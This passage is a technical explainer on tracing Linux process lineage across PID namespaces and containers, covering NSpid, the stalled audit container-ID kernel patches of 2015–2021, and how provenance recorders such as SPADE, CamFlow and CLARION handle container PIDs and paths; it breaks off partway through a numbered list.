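# Tracing process lineage across containers, namespaces and sandboxes

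## How containers give one process several identities

A process is a running program, and on Linux nearly every process was started by another. Process lineage is the chain of these starts. If a web server launches a shell and the shell launches a download tool, the download tool's lineage runs back through the shell and the server to the first process the machine ran at boot. Administrators use lineage to learn why something is running. Investigators use it to trace malicious software back to its point of entry, and people who let AI agents run commands use it to see what those commands started.

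Process lineage is fairly easy to trace on a machine with a single set of process numbers, but containers complicate it. A container is a group of processes that share the machine's kernel, the core of the operating system, but have a private view of some of its resources. The list of processes is usually one of those resources, so the same process has one number inside the container and another on the host, the machine running the container.

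### Fork, exec and the graph they leave

Linux starts a program in two steps. First, an existing process calls `fork`, and the kernel creates a copy of it, called the child. The kernel gives the child its own process identifier (PID) and records the original process's PID as the child's parent PID. According to the Linux manual page *fork(2)*, the call returns the child's PID to the parent, so a single logged event can record both PIDs. The child runs the same program as its parent until it calls `execve`, which replaces that program with another without changing the child's PID.

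*CLARION* (Chen, Irshad and colleagues, 2021), a paper on tracking activity across containers, gives a small example. A `bash` shell with PID 2976 forks a child with PID 3030. The child also runs `bash` until it calls `execve`, becomes `cat` (a program that prints files) and reads `/etc/passwd`. Anyone who identified processes by program name would see a shell disappear and an unrelated `cat` start, but the unchanged PID shows that they are the same process.

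The kernel eventually reuses the PID of a process that has exited, so a long record needs each process's start time as well as its PID. A process's parent PID can also change. If the parent exits first, the kernel assigns the orphan to another process, and tools that list running processes then show that process as the parent. A later snapshot may therefore miss the original parent, which a record made at the time of the fork preserves.

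Researchers store such records as a provenance graph. Bilot, Jiang and Pasquier (2026), in *PIDSMaker*, define it as a directed graph *G* = (*V*, *E*), in which the nodes *V* are processes, files and network sockets and the edges *E* are interactions between them. A process node may carry the path of its program and its command line. An edge usually carries the type of system call, which is a program's request to the kernel, and a timestamp. In the notation of *ProGQL* (2025), a query system for investigating attacks, each logged event is a triple of subject, operation and object, or the same triple turned round. The example above comes to three of them:

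- (`bash` 2976, fork, `bash` 3030)
- (`bash` 3030, execve, `cat` 3030)
- (`/etc/passwd`, read, `cat` 3030)

The lineage of `cat` is the path back along the fork and execve edges. The read edge records which data the process read, which lineage alone does not include. Bilot and colleagues put the size of production graphs at millions of nodes and edges.

The recorder determines how much of this a graph contains. *ProvMark* (Chan, Pasquier and colleagues, 2019) compared three recorders. It ran pairs of small programs that were identical except for one system call, and treated the difference between their graphs as the recorder's representation of that call. SPADE, which reads the kernel's audit log, produced a large graph for `execve` and a small one for `fork`. OPUS, which intercepts calls to the C library, did the reverse and did not record `clone`, a more general relative of `fork`. CamFlow,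 which hooks into the kernel, produced small graphs for both `execve` and `fork`.

SPADE also drew a child process created with `vfork` as a node with no edge to its parent. `vfork`, a variant of `fork`, suspends the parent while the child starts running. Linux audit records a system call when the call returns, so the child's own calls appeared in the log before the `vfork` that created it. This happened without containers, so the order of records can break a lineage even when there is only one set of process IDs.

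### One process, one number per level

The double numbering comes from the PID namespace, a group of processes with its own set of PIDs. Linux 2.6.24 introduced the feature. Emelyanov and Kolyshkin (2007), in *PID namespaces in the 2.6.24 kernel*, described it in November 2007, before that release, as the work of the OpenVZ container project with help from IBM. Corbet (2025), in *Namespace reference counting and listns()*, dates it to the earlier 2.6.19 release, in 2006. That date is hard to reconcile with the developers' mail, in which Emelyanov (2007), in *[PATCH 0/20] Pid namespaces*, was still sending out the code in August 2007.

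The developers wanted to move running containers between machines. Programs are written on the assumption that a process's PID won't change, but another process on the new machine may already have that PID. A PID namespace lets the container keep its PIDs after the move.

According to the Linux manual page *pid_namespaces(7)*, PID namespaces form a tree. The root is the initial namespace, where the host's own processes run, and each new namespace is a child of the namespace of the process that created it. Since Linux 3.7, the kernel has limited the nesting to a depth of 32. A new process gets one PID in its own namespace and one in every ancestor namespace up to the root, but none in sibling or child namespaces.

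Emelyanov and Kolyshkin explain that the kernel's structure for a PID held a single integer before PID namespaces were added. Afterwards it held an array with one entry per namespace level, each containing one of the process's PIDs and the namespace in which that PID is valid.

To signal a process or change its priority, a caller must give that process's PID, which the kernel interprets in the caller's namespace. A host process can therefore address every process in every container, while a process in a container can address only those in its own namespace and in namespaces below it. An earlier posting of the code, *[PATCH 00/17] Pid-NS(V3) Enable multiple pid namespaces*, compares this to directories, where a program confined to one folder can open its subfolders but not neighboring folders.

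A process can create a PID namespace by calling `clone` or `unshare` with the flag `CLONE_NEWPID`. The child created by `clone` has PID 1 in the new namespace, whereas after `unshare` the caller's next child becomes PID 1. A process can also call `setns` to place its future children in an existing namespace, provided that namespace is the caller's own or lies below it. None of these calls moves the caller, because many programs and libraries assume that their own PID never changes. The kernel fixes a process's whole set of PIDs when it starts, so a record of them stays valid until the process exits.

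The process with PID 1 in a namespace becomes the parent of any process orphaned there, as the first process on an ordinary Linux system does. If it exits, the kernel kills every other process in the namespace.

### A worked example, three levels deep

Suppose a build server runs a container, and a container engine inside that container starts a second container. The first process of the inner container has PID 48210 on the host, 57 in the outer container and 1 in the inner one. Its parent is a helper process of the nested engine, which runs in the outer container. The helper has PID 48195 on the host, 52 in the outer container and no PID in the inner one.

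Linux shows these numbers in `/proc`, a directory tree in which each visible process appears as a folder named after its PID. The file `status` in that folder has a line called `NSpid`, for the PIDs in successive namespaces, and a line called `PPid`, for the parent. The same process reads differently from each level:

| `/proc` belongs to | File | `NSpid` | `PPid` |
|---|---|---|---|
| Host | `/proc/48210/status` | 48210 57 1 | 48195 |
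| Outer container | `/proc/57/status` | 57 1 | 52 |
| Inner container | `/proc/1/status` | 1 | 0 |

According to the Linux manual page *proc_pid_status(5)*, the leftmost number is the PID in the namespace of the process that mounted this copy of `/proc`, and the numbers to its right are the PIDs in successively deeper namespaces. On the host, the line shows all of the process's PIDs. Inside a container, it leaves out the PIDs from outer namespaces and gives no sign that they exist.

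For years Linux had no such line. In November 2010 a reader commented under Emelyanov and Kolyshkin's article, asking how to find a process's outer PID from its inner one. Chen (2015), in *[PATCH v10 1/2] /proc/PID/status*, proposed the field to solve the same problem: container users knew only the inside PID, and the host's administrator could not tell from it which process was misbehaving. The field has been in the kernel since Linux 4.1. The patch's example is a process with PID 21776 on the host, 5 one level down and 1 at the bottom. Its session identifier, which is the PID of the process leading its terminal session, is 21729, 1 and 0 at the same three levels. The kernel prints 0 at the bottom because the session leader is in a namespace above that one and has no PID there.

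`NSpid` lists PIDs without naming the namespaces they belong to, and a second container on the same host may also have a process 57. A PID inside a container therefore identifies a process only together with an identifier for its namespace. The kernel supplies this identifier. In the CLARION paper's example, the container's PID namespace is 4026532270 and the host's is 4026531836.

The line also makes it easier to translate host PIDs into container PIDs than the reverse. An administrator who knows host PID 48210 can read 57 and 1 directly. To get from PID 57 in that container to 48210, a tool has to search the `status` files of the host's processes for one with the right number in the right namespace, or use the translation calls that kernel developers took up much later. When the process exits, its folder in `/proc` disappears along with the mapping, which is a problem for commands that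 run for only a few milliseconds.

The view a tool gets from `/proc` depends on which process mounted it, not on which process opens the file. A monitor that runs in a container and reads the container's own `/proc` will not find the host's PIDs or the host's processes. If the same monitor reads the host's `/proc`, it sees all three levels.

### Parents that read as zero

A zero like the one in the bottom row of the table usually means that the process's parent is outside the namespace. The first process in every namespace has one because its creator is in a namespace further up. A process that enters later through `setns` also has one, and *Namespaces in operation, part 4* (Kerrisk, 2013) demonstrates how this affects the process tree.

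A small program ran as PID 1 in a new namespace and as PID 9147 on the host. A launcher, run from a second terminal, used `setns` to place its child in that namespace. Inside the namespace, the child had PID 2 and its parent PID appeared as 0. PID 2 then forked a child, PID 3, and exited. After that, PID 3's parent appeared as PID 1.

The launcher actually started PID 2, which started PID 3. Someone who looked only from inside at the end would conclude that PID 1 had started PID 3, and would see no trace of the launcher. This case is common because container tools do the same thing when a user runs an extra command in a running container.

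The kernel gives an orphan to the first process in the namespace of the orphan's parent, so a process that came in through `setns` can pass to an adopter outside its own namespace. A nearer ancestor can instead register itself as the adopter of orphaned descendants, and the container runtime containerd relies on this. The program runc creates the container's first process and exits, and a small supervising process that keeps running becomes the parent. The host's process list then shows the supervisor above the container and no longer shows runc.

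### What the other namespaces hide

Chen and colleagues count eight types of namespace in Linux. Besides the PID namespace, three of them directly affect a provenance graph.

A mount namespace gives its processes their own arrangement of file systems. When a process in a Docker container opens `/etc/passwd`, it gets a file stored on the host deep under `/var/lib/docker/overlay2/`, separate from the host's own `/etc/passwd`. A new mount namespace starts with its parent's view of the file systems, as Reshetova, Karhunen and colleagues (2014) point out in *Security of OS-level virtualization technologies*, so the namespace alone hides little. The host's files disappear from that view only when the container software switches to a new root directory and detaches the old one.

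A network namespace gives its processes separate interfaces, addresses and routing tables. Two containers can therefore run unrelated servers that both listen on 127.0.0.1:8080. Traffic from outside usually reaches a container through a port on the host and a forwarding rule, so different addresses seen on the host and inside the container may belong to the same connection.

A user namespace maps user IDs inside a container to user IDs on the host, so a process can be root, the user with full privileges, inside the container and an ordinary user outside. This causes little trouble for record-keeping, because Linux audit logs the host user ID in every record and Docker does not create a user namespace by default.

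The audit log, however, reports PIDs inconsistently. The `cat` process with host PID 3030 was PID 10 inside its container. If a recorder takes 10 from one field and 3030 from another, it records one process as two (fragmentation). Identifying files by path alone causes a different error, in which the recorder merges two password files into one (ambiguity).

### Namespace, cgroup, container, pod, microVM

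While a namespace changes what processes see, a cgroup (short for control group) is a group of processes to which the kernel applies limits on memory, processor time and other resources. Cgroups are arranged in a hierarchy, and container software normally puts each container in its own. A cgroup's path often includes the container's identifier, so monitors use it to identify which container a process belongs to. They can't use the path to determine that process IDs 10 and 3030 refer to the same process.

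The Linux kernel has no container object. Reshetova and colleagues contrast two designs. FreeBSD and Solaris attach a structure describing the container to each process. Mainline Linux provides separate namespaces and leaves other software to combine them, which is more flexible and let developers add one type at a time. According to Corbet's history, each type was added when somebody needed it, with no overall design at the start. Docker combines five namespaces for a container (PID, mount, network, inter-process communication and host name), then starts the application as the first process inside. Docker, rather than the kernel, records that these namespaces belong together and what the container is called.

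Containers and PID namespaces do not have to match one to one. In *Observability and Chaos Engineering on System Calls for Containerized Applications in Docker*, Simonsson, Zhang and colleagues (2019) let a monitoring process share a namespace with the container under study, so they could observe the container's processes without changing its contents.

Kubernetes, the most widely used system for running containers across many machines, groups them into pods of one or more containers that it always places together on one machine. The containers in a pod can share a PID namespace if the user asks for it. If a pod with a shared namespace holds a web server and a log collector, their `NSpid` lines on the host might read `51002 7` and `51040 15`, with the same namespace identifier for both. The namespace then identifies the pod, and only the cgroup distinguishes the two containers. PID 1 in that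 namespace is a tiny process that Kubernetes runs to hold the pod's namespaces open, so an orphan left by the web server gets a parent that belongs to neither the web server nor the log collector.

Unlike containers, which share one kernel, a microVM is a small virtual machine that starts quickly and runs its own kernel, called the guest kernel, on emulated hardware. The guest kernel keeps its own process table. The program that runs the virtual machine appears on the host as an ordinary process with an ordinary PID. Processes inside the guest have no host PIDs, so a process with PID 57 in the guest is not listed in any `NSpid` line on the host. Linking a guest process to the host's process records requires information from inside the guest.

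### Two questions

Attempts to link the host's and the container's views of a process have pursued two questions. One is which process inside the container a given host process corresponds to. The kernel keeps this mapping only while the process is running, so a tracer must record the process's PID inside the container, along with an identifier for the namespace, before the process exits.

The other question is who asked for the container, and the process tree often doesn't show this. A Docker command sends a request over a socket to a background service, which has the container started, so the container isn't forked from the user's command. In the worked example, the engine ran inside the outer container, so the outer container appears as the 57 in the middle of the line. If a process in the outer container had sent its request to the host's own engine instead, the new container's namespace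 would be a direct child of the host's. The line for its first process would read `48210 1` and its parent would be on the host, so neither the line nor the parent would identify the container that sent the request.

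## The proposal for a container identifier in the Linux audit log, 2015–2021

Linux audit writes a record when a process makes a system call that an administrator has chosen to watch. The record contains the process's PID, its parent's PID, the user ID and the program's path, but nothing about containers. Suppose two containers run the same software and a process in one of them changes `/etc/shadow`, the file of password hashes. The record would show the same path and program name, and often the same user ID, whichever container the process ran in. Once the process had exited, an administrator could not tell from the log alone which container it had been in.

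Between 2015 and 2021 Richard Guy Briggs, a kernel security engineer at Red Hat, tried to fix this by having the kernel attach a container number to audit records. Child processes would inherit the number from their parents, so it would provide a coarse form of lineage, tying every process in a container to the moment a program set up that container.

### Why the log had no name for a container

Audit already used two inherited identifiers. A user ID changes when someone runs `sudo`, so it does not establish who typed a command. The kernel therefore also keeps a login ID, which stays the same after `sudo`, and a session ID, which ties each action to one login. In *audit*, a message to the kernel mailing lists, Grubb (2015) pointed out that nobody had needed either ID until auditing requirements called for them, and he wanted something similar for containers. His example was a container that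 should have its own `/etc/shadow`. If a process in it opens the host's copy, somebody has misconfigured the container or something has escaped from it. A log reader can notice this only if the record identifies the container.

Briggs's patches of April 2015 instead logged the identifiers of each process's namespaces. Grubb doubted that anyone could use these identifiers to link related events. A log reader would have to collect several namespace numbers per process and work out which combination belonged to which container, even though containers can share some namespaces with each other or with the host. Briggs later concluded that namespace numbers were also too cumbersome for filtering. Administrators need to discard unimportant messages before they fill the queue and crowd out important ones, and security certifications require the ability to do this.

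Developers of `perf`, the Linux performance profiler, had the same problem. Aravinda (2016), in *Audit, namespaces, and containers*, a comment on the Linux news site LWN, described two attempts to identify a container's events, one with a new type of namespace and one with the cgroup namespace. Aravinda preferred a number set by the software that starts the container. Another reader suggested that the container engine could call `setsid` to start a new session, whose ID would mark the container without any change to the kernel. A third reader, who was trying to separate the logs of several Docker containers, reported that the containers all had the same session ID. This is because, in the kernel's code, audit takes its session ID from a counter that advances when the kernel records a login, and `setsid` does not change it.

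### The dispute over a kernel concept

Eric Biederman, a kernel developer who worked on namespaces, objected that Grubb wanted a global identifier in a system where only relative ones make sense. A PID, for instance, identifies a process only within a namespace. Biederman wrote that a global container number "isn't going to happen". Grubb answered that the number did not have to be valid from the host down through every layer, as long as each layer could find the events of the containers it had started.

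Paul Moore, who maintained the audit code, agreed with Biederman that containers are not a kernel construct, but he also agreed with Grubb that audit needed a way to identify them. Moore wrote that the kernel should not generate the identifiers, because different tools define a container differently. He wanted user space (software outside the kernel) to choose a token that the kernel would only carry and log, as it does with login and session IDs. He called those two IDs necessary evils and thought audit could tolerate one more.

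Biederman replied that the token was close to nonsense without a definition of a container. He asked whether every connection to an FTP server or every Chrome tab would count as one. Ordinary users can create containers, so he asked what would stop a container from falsely identifying itself as another. He also asked what would happen when a process entered an existing container through `setns`, and who would modify every program that creates containers, down to the `unshare` command. He was willing to look at patches if someone stated a clear purpose and allowed for nesting. Briggs's later design addresses false claims, `setns` and nesting, but not the need to modify every program. If a tool creates a container without setting a number, the new processes keep their parent's number.

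Some developers accepted the need for an identifier but did not want a mechanism that only audit could use. In LWN's *Comments on "An audit container ID proposal"* (2018), one reader argued for a general process tag, such as José Bollo's PTAGS, that audit could share with other parts of the system. The audit developers had already said that earlier attempts at a general facility had failed, and that they would try to move to one if it appeared. The reader thought the need for an identifier in audit was a good reason to merge a general tag. Moore also rejected Casey Schaufler's proposal to connect the identifier with work on running several security modules at once. Moore (2018) wrote that audit can run without any security module, and that he did not want one complicated change to depend on another.

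A separate proposal in 2019 would have made containers kernel objects. jejb (2019), in *Containers as kernel objects — again*, another reader comment, argued that any kernel definition rules out containers that do not fit it. Docker usually omits the user namespace, the containers in a Kubernetes pod share some namespaces, and the commenter's own containers for building software for other processors resembled neither. With the audit number, user space decides where a container begins and ends. Even whether the number stands for a container or a whole pod remains the orchestrator's choice. (On the mailing list, "orchestrator" covers any program that sets up containers.)

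Moore worked to keep the number from becoming a general container ID by accident. In the discussion under Briggs (2018), in *audit*, he wrote that one line scared him more than anything else in the patches because it added a `containerid` field to the kernel's main structure for a process, where any other part of the kernel could start using it. He proposed a separate structure for audit's data, and Briggs adopted it. Biederman formally objected to a patch because the name of its file, `containerid`, did not limit the number to audit, and Briggs renamed the file `audit_containerid`.

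These limits disappointed Simo Sorce and Tycho Andersen. Sorce had hoped the kernel would help identify containers, and complained that the audit developers were pleasing no one. Andersen thought the "audit only" label made no real difference. But the restriction would have kept ordinary monitoring tools from using the number, because Briggs's patches required the same privilege to read it as to set it.

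### How a container gets its number

The orchestrator creates the container's first process. Before that process runs the container's program, the orchestrator writes a number to `/proc/PID/audit_containerid`, where `PID` is the new process's ID. The kernel checks that the writer has `CAP_AUDIT_CONTROL`, one of the privileges into which Linux divides the powers of root. It also checks that the new process has no children or additional threads yet, because they would not receive the number, and that no other orchestrator is using the same number. If the checks pass, the kernel stores the number and logs the assignment, and every later child inherits the number. When the last process with that number exits, the kernel logs the end of the container.

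Briggs (2021) includes the output of a test in which a Perl script acted as the orchestrator. When the script wrote a container identifier for a process, it produced one event with several records, including a `SYSCALL` record about the script and a `CONTAINER_OP` record about the process that received the identifier.

| Record | Field | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Both | `msg=audit(1606404267.551:174524)` | The time in seconds since 1970, then a serial number that joins the records of one event |
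| `SYSCALL` | `pid=8724`, `ppid=6827` | The script and its parent |
| `SYSCALL` | `auid=0`, `ses=1` | The login ID (root) and login session behind the script |
| `SYSCALL` | `syscall=1`, `success=yes`, `exit=20` | A successful `write` of 20 bytes: 19 digits and a line break |
| `CONTAINER_OP` | `op=set` | An assignment |
| `CONTAINER_OP` | `opid=8730` | The host PID of the process that received the number |
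| `CONTAINER_OP` | `contid=4515122123205246976` | The new number |
| `CONTAINER_OP` | `old-contid=-1` | The process had no number before |

The `CONTAINER_OP` record does not show whether the assignment succeeded. In another example from Briggs (2021, *audit*), the write of 123456 fails because the number is not free. The `CONTAINER_OP` record still contains `op=set` and `contid=123456`, as it would after a success, and only the `SYSCALL` record contains `success=no`. A tool that read only the `CONTAINER_OP` record would put the process in a container it had never joined.

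Once a process has a container number, the kernel adds a `CONTAINER_ID` record to each of its logged events. In Briggs's example, a process with container number 123459 creates a file in `/tmp`. The event contains the usual records for the system call and the path, plus one with `contid=123459`. An administrator can write a filter rule on `contid` to log only that container's file activity.

When a parent exits and the kernel gives the orphan to another process, the orphan keeps its container identifier, so it can still be traced to its container even though the process tree has changed. The identifier does not help when a process has one PID on the host and another inside the container. The `CONTAINER_OP` record contains the host PID but not the one inside the container, so it could not be used to correct audit records that contain the wrong PID.

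Users often run an additional command in a running container, and the new process then needs the container's existing number. The kernel allows only the process that first assigned the number to assign it again, so nobody can do so after that process exits. Because runc is short-lived, it would have been a poor choice for assigning numbers, and a longer-lived part of the container software would have had to do it.

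Readers on LWN also worried about timing. The orchestrator has to label a process after it is created but before it starts any children, so the orchestrator must pause the process in the meantime. Briggs's next version eased this problem a little by letting a process with the required privilege set its own identifier.

### Containers inside containers

Briggs several times changed the rules for setting a container's identifier, mostly because a process in a container may start a container of its own. His second written proposal, *RFC(v2): Audit Kernel Container IDs* (Briggs, 2017), gave each container a 128-bit UUID and created a new privilege for setting it. Grubb asked why an existing audit privilege would not do. He also thought the kernel should do less. In his view, it only had to register the identifier and attach it to events, and the container manager could log the rest.

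Participants then debated whether anyone should be able to change a container's identifier after it was set. One argued for a write-once rule, because a program that can change its identifier can hide its actions from audit. Moore (2017) and Briggs had considered this rule, but it would make a nested orchestrator impossible. Moore was not sure why anyone would want one until Aleksa Sarai explained that people commonly run container runtimes inside LXC containers, which behave like whole Linux systems. Biederman (2017) suggested settling the simple case first. He guessed that nested containers would matter to an auditor only when an audit daemon, the program that collects the records, could run inside a container.

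Briggs (2018), in *RFC(V3): Audit Kernel Container IDs*, settled on a compromise. Each process could have its number set once, and a child that inherited a number could still receive one new number of its own. Developers had discussed sizes from 32 bits to a string of 36 characters. Briggs returned to 64 bits at Moore's suggestion, since a later kernel could widen the number without breaking programs. A 64-bit number is too short to hold Docker's container identifiers, so the orchestrator would have to keep its own table matching numbers to containers. Hallyn (2018) agreed that the design was ready for prototype code.

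In the March 2018 code, the kernel treated a process's container identifier as inherited if it matched the parent's, and allowed only inherited identifiers to be replaced.

Suppose this rule had applied on the build server from the previous section, with 200 as the outer container's number and 300 as the number the nested engine chose for the inner one. The engine's helper, host PID 48195, has inherited 200 and passes it on to the inner container's first process, host PID 48210. The engine then writes 300 for that process, and the kernel logs an assignment with `opid=48210`, `old-contid=200` and `contid=300`. From then on, events in the inner container carry only 300. An administrator who filtered for 200 would miss them, and an investigator would need that single assignment record to connect 300 to 200.

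Version 4 of the patches, in July 2018, removed the ban on setting a number more than once. Version 7 narrowed this by letting an orchestrator give a second number only to its own descendants, and only to create a nested container. The kernel also began to store which container enclosed which, so if container 300 was inside container 200, a filter for 200 would also match events in 300. By version 9, posted in June 2020 (Briggs, 2020, *audit*), events listed every enclosing container. Commas separated the numbers and a caret marked nesting, so an event in container 300 would carry something like `300,^200`. Versions 7 and 8 had capped the depth of nesting, partly because a long list could overflow the record, but version 9 dropped the cap.

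Even as root, an orchestrator in its own user namespace does not hold `CAP_AUDIT_CONTROL` on the host, so Briggs added a second file, `capcontainerid`, through which the host could designate such a process as an orchestrator.

Briggs's design records which container a process belongs to, but it records who requested the container only when the requester's own descendants built it. If a process in container 200 instead requested a container from the host's Docker engine, the kernel would log `old-contid=-1` for the new container's first process, and the `SYSCALL` record would identify the software on the host that wrote the new container's identifier. The log would not connect the new container to container 200.

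### Packets that belong to no process

A process inherits its container identifier, but an incoming network packet does not yet belong to a process. Briggs pointed out in 2015 that when the kernel logs such a packet, it can use the network namespace to narrow the packet down to the containers that share that namespace. Moore admitted that he had been thinking only of system calls. He considered the namespace's identifier sufficient, because software in the container must make a system call to receive the packet's data, and the record of that call could include the container's identifier.

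Briggs eventually had the kernel keep a list for each network namespace, containing the container identifiers of its processes. When the firewall logged a packet, the kernel added the whole list to the event. In his test, two `sleep` processes with the identifiers 123451 and 123452 shared a namespace, and the shell then sent a `ping` to the machine's own address. The event for that packet included `contid=123452,123451`.

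Neither container had sent that packet. The `ping` came from the test's own shell, which had no number, and the `sleep` processes only waited. The record is therefore ambiguous, because it lists every container that could have been involved. For a container with a private network namespace, the list has one entry and is probably right. Containers in a Kubernetes pod share a network namespace, so if each had its own number, the record for every packet would list all of them.

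### Why the series stalled

In January 2019, five months after version 4, Guenter Roeck asked in a mail exchange (*audit*, 2019) whether Briggs had abandoned the patches. Briggs had not, but some of his questions from the last round were still unanswered, and he said he would welcome other reviewers to ease the load on the main maintainer.

Moore also wanted developers of container software to try the interface before he merged it. In May 2019 Daniel Walsh said that he and Mrunal Patel had reviewed it and could support it in the container tools CRI-O and Podman. The tools needed a kernel with the feature, and Moore (2019), in *audit*, offered to build test kernels for Walsh and Patel and asked how long a trial version would take.

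The design was still changing. Biederman warned that using `/proc` would become more awkward as mount namespaces gave processes different views of it, and suggested netlink, a message channel between programs and the kernel. Version 7 added netlink access and version 8 removed it. Version 10, posted in December 2020, listed approvals that two reviewers had given only to earlier code. When Moore asked about this in the discussion of Briggs (2020), in *audit*, Briggs apologized and agreed to repost. He posted version 11 three weeks later without those approvals.

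Moore reviewed version 11 in detail only after he had finished adding audit support for io_uring, a newer way for programs to request input and output. He had proposed that work in September 2021, and by the time of the review he had lost his copy of Briggs's patches. He asked for corrections but did not reject the patches. He found that the code released one object twice, that some of its locking looked wrong, and that the check on which nested orchestrators could set numbers did not match its description. He had little or nothing to add on several other patches.

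The container identifier was still outside the mainline kernel in autumn 2021, held up by slow review, an unfinished trial in container software and defects in the code. That review does not show whether a 2026 kernel includes the feature. A kernel that does will define `AUDIT_CONTAINER_OP` in `include/uapi/linux/audit.h` and create `audit_containerid` in `fs/proc/base.c`. A 2026 patch by Salaün, in *security*, revived the 2015 idea of adding namespace identifiers to audit records. The kernel assigns those identifiers itself and never reuses them, but each one identifies a namespace, so a log reader would still have to find out which container that namespace belonged to.

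## Provenance graphs across namespaces, 2017–2023

While kernel developers argued over adding a container ID to the audit log, provenance researchers had to work without one. They wanted a graph that would let an investigator trace a suspicious file or connection back to the process responsible, even across container boundaries. Linux's namespace identifiers, which Briggs found too cumbersome for filtering audit messages, were an obvious thing to include. But such a graph also needs consistent PIDs, paths and addresses, and audit records often give these as seen inside the container.

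### Split processes and merged files

Chen and colleagues show an audit record that the kernel made while runc was setting up a container. It mixes two sets of numbers:

| Field | Value | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| `syscall` | 56 | The call was `clone` |
| `pid` | 5903 | The caller's host PID |
| `ppid` | 5880 | The host PID of the caller's parent |
| `exit` | 2 | The number of the new task inside the container |

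On an ordinary host, PID 2 belongs to a kernel thread that starts at boot, so it can't be something runc has just created. The kernel takes `pid` and `ppid` from the host's namespace. The `exit` field holds whatever the call returned to the program, and `clone` returns a number that is valid in its caller's namespace. (The flags in this record, 3d0f00, request a new thread rather than a separate process. Linux numbers both from the same sequence, so a fork produces the same mismatch.)

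A recorder that takes a child's PID from the `exit` field splits one process into two. In the `cat` example from the first section, SPADE draws a fork edge from `bash` 2976 to a new node, `bash` 10. The child's own audit records have its host PID, 3030, so SPADE attaches the `execve` and the read of the password file to a second node that has no parent. An investigator tracing back from the file can get no further than 3030.

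Ambiguity, the opposite error, links unrelated events. In another record, a `cat` process with host PID 22422 opens a file inside a container. The record gives the working directory as `/` and the file as `/etc/passwd`, as it would for the host's own password file. A graph that identifies files by path will show one file with two readers. The record also contains inode and device numbers, which would distinguish the two files but don't give the location of the container's file on the host.

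Both errors can occur at once in network connections. In Chen and colleagues' example, a program in a container listens on port 4000, and the host forwards its own port 8000 to it. A second program outside the container listens on the host's port 4000. Audit records the same local address for both listeners, so the graph merges them. A remote machine's log shows a connection to port 8000, but no listener in the graph has that port, so the graph doesn't link the connection to any listener.

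Sysdig, a widely used tracing tool, has the same problems as Linux audit. The LTTng tracer can record a lower-level fork event that contains both PIDs, which prevents the split, but its file paths are still ambiguous. FreeBSD jails and Solaris zones do not renumber processes, so their logs avoid the PID error but still contain ambiguous paths.

### What CamFlow and Winnower recover

*Practical Whole-System Provenance Capture* (Pasquier, Moyer and colleagues, 2017) describes CamFlow, which solves part of the problem of tracing provenance across namespaces. CamFlow records events inside the kernel using Linux's security module hooks, which run when the kernel creates an object, such as a process or file, or checks access to one. It attaches its own data to each object and identifies the object by that data, whatever name a program uses for it, so it does not depend on the process ID that `clone`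 returns.

In the `cat` example, CamFlow records a task with PID 3030 on the host and PID 10 inside the container. It represents the two password files as separate nodes because they are separate kernel objects, and it gives the container's file its full path on the host. The graph has neither of the two errors.

CamFlow's graph does not show where a container begins and ends. Pasquier and colleagues leave that to the applications that read the graph, which can group processes by namespace, cgroup or security label. A sample record on the CamFlow project's website has six namespace identifiers on the task itself, but in the graph that Chen and colleagues examined, the PID namespace was on a separate node for the process's memory. An application had to search through successive versions of the task to find the right memory node. CamFlow also did not record a file's path inside the container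 or its mount namespace.

CamFlow identifies a packet by its addresses, ports and sequence number, so two machines can independently compute the same identifier for it. Port forwarding to a container changes some of those fields, so the identifiers no longer match. Pasquier and colleagues leave matching these packets to later processing.

With CamFlow recording everything, a fork took 6% longer and an `execve` 3% longer. Compiling a kernel took 2% longer. In a set of server benchmarks, the worst result was a 22% drop in throughput for one Redis database operation. Users also have to run a kernel with CamFlow built in.

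*Towards Scalable Cluster Auditing through Grammatical Inference over Provenance Graphs* (Hassan, Lemay and colleagues, 2018) presents Winnower, a system for spotting the one container in a cluster that behaves differently from its copies. Winnower runs on Linux audit and SPADE, with the Linux security module SELinux switched on. Docker then gives each container a unique SELinux label, which its processes, files and sockets carry. Winnower looks up each label's container and image in Docker's cluster manager. It can therefore match every process in the graph to a container, but it doesn't translate the PID that `clone` returns, so the graph still splits at a fork inside a container.

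Winnower can ignore PIDs for its main purpose. It removes them, along with timestamps, before comparing copies of a service, because they differ between copies that do the same thing. It then merges repeated structures into a compact model. In tests with three server programs, the central machine received about 150 kilobytes an hour instead of 0.6 gigabytes. The full graph stays on the machine that recorded it, and an investigator who needs actual PIDs has to go back to it. That graph is split into separate pieces because, as Hassan and colleagues acknowledge, their recorder cannot follow the whole process tree. They join the pieces under a dummy root, which holds them in one graph but does not show which process started which.

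In one case study, an administrator had left Docker's control port open to the internet, and an outsider used it to start a container. An investigator could follow the provenance graph backward from the suspicious process and identify the open port as the way in, because the graph also records network connections. The process tree alone would have ended at Docker's background service, without showing where the request for the container came from.

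The table compares how the recorders handle the `cat` example.

| Recorder | Process that becomes `cat` | The two password files | Container boundary |
|---|---|---|---|
| SPADE | Split | Merged | Not marked |
| Winnower | Split | Merged, according to Chen and colleagues | Marked |
| CamFlow | Whole | Separate | Left to applications |
| CLARION | Whole | Separate | Marked |

The "merged" entry for Winnower is less certain than the others because Chen and colleagues had no access to the system. Docker labels files as well as processes, so a recorder that treated the label as part of a file's identity would keep the two password files apart. The labels cannot repair the split process, because that error comes from a wrong process ID.

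### How CLARION translates PIDs, paths and addresses

CLARION extends SPADE and still uses Linux audit, but adds kernel modules to capture information that audit omits. For each kind of name, it records both the container's version and the host's where both exist.

Chen and colleagues considered three simpler ways to find a new process's host PID. They could have connected each process to the parent PID in its own records, but when `clone` is called with the `CLONE_PARENT` flag, that PID belongs to the caller's parent rather than the caller. They could have matched each `clone` with the next new process by time, but audit timestamps are too coarse to guarantee the order. They could have read the `status` files in `/proc`, but `/proc` does not notify a program when a process appears, so CLARION would have had to check it constantly, with prohibitive overhead.

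One approach uses a kernel module that intercepts `clone`, `fork` and `vfork`. When a call creates a child, the module uses the returned PID to find the child's host PID with the kernel function `pid_nr()`, which reads the host's entry in the kernel's array of the child's PIDs. Because the module acts during the call, it can catch a command that starts and finishes between two checks of `/proc`.

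Suppose that on the build server from the first section, the inner container's first process (host PID 48210) forks a child. The child has PID 48233 on the host, 61 in the outer container and 2 in the inner one. Audit logs `pid=48210` and `exit=2`. CLARION translates the 2 into 48233 and records both on the child's node, but it has no field for the outer container's PID, 61.

For file paths, CLARION relies on a habit that container engines share. To give a container its own file system, the engine's setup process moves into the directory that will become the container's root. It then calls `pivot_root` or `chroot` to make that directory the root. CLARION follows this in four steps:

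1. When a process calls `chdir`, CLARION saves the new working directory.
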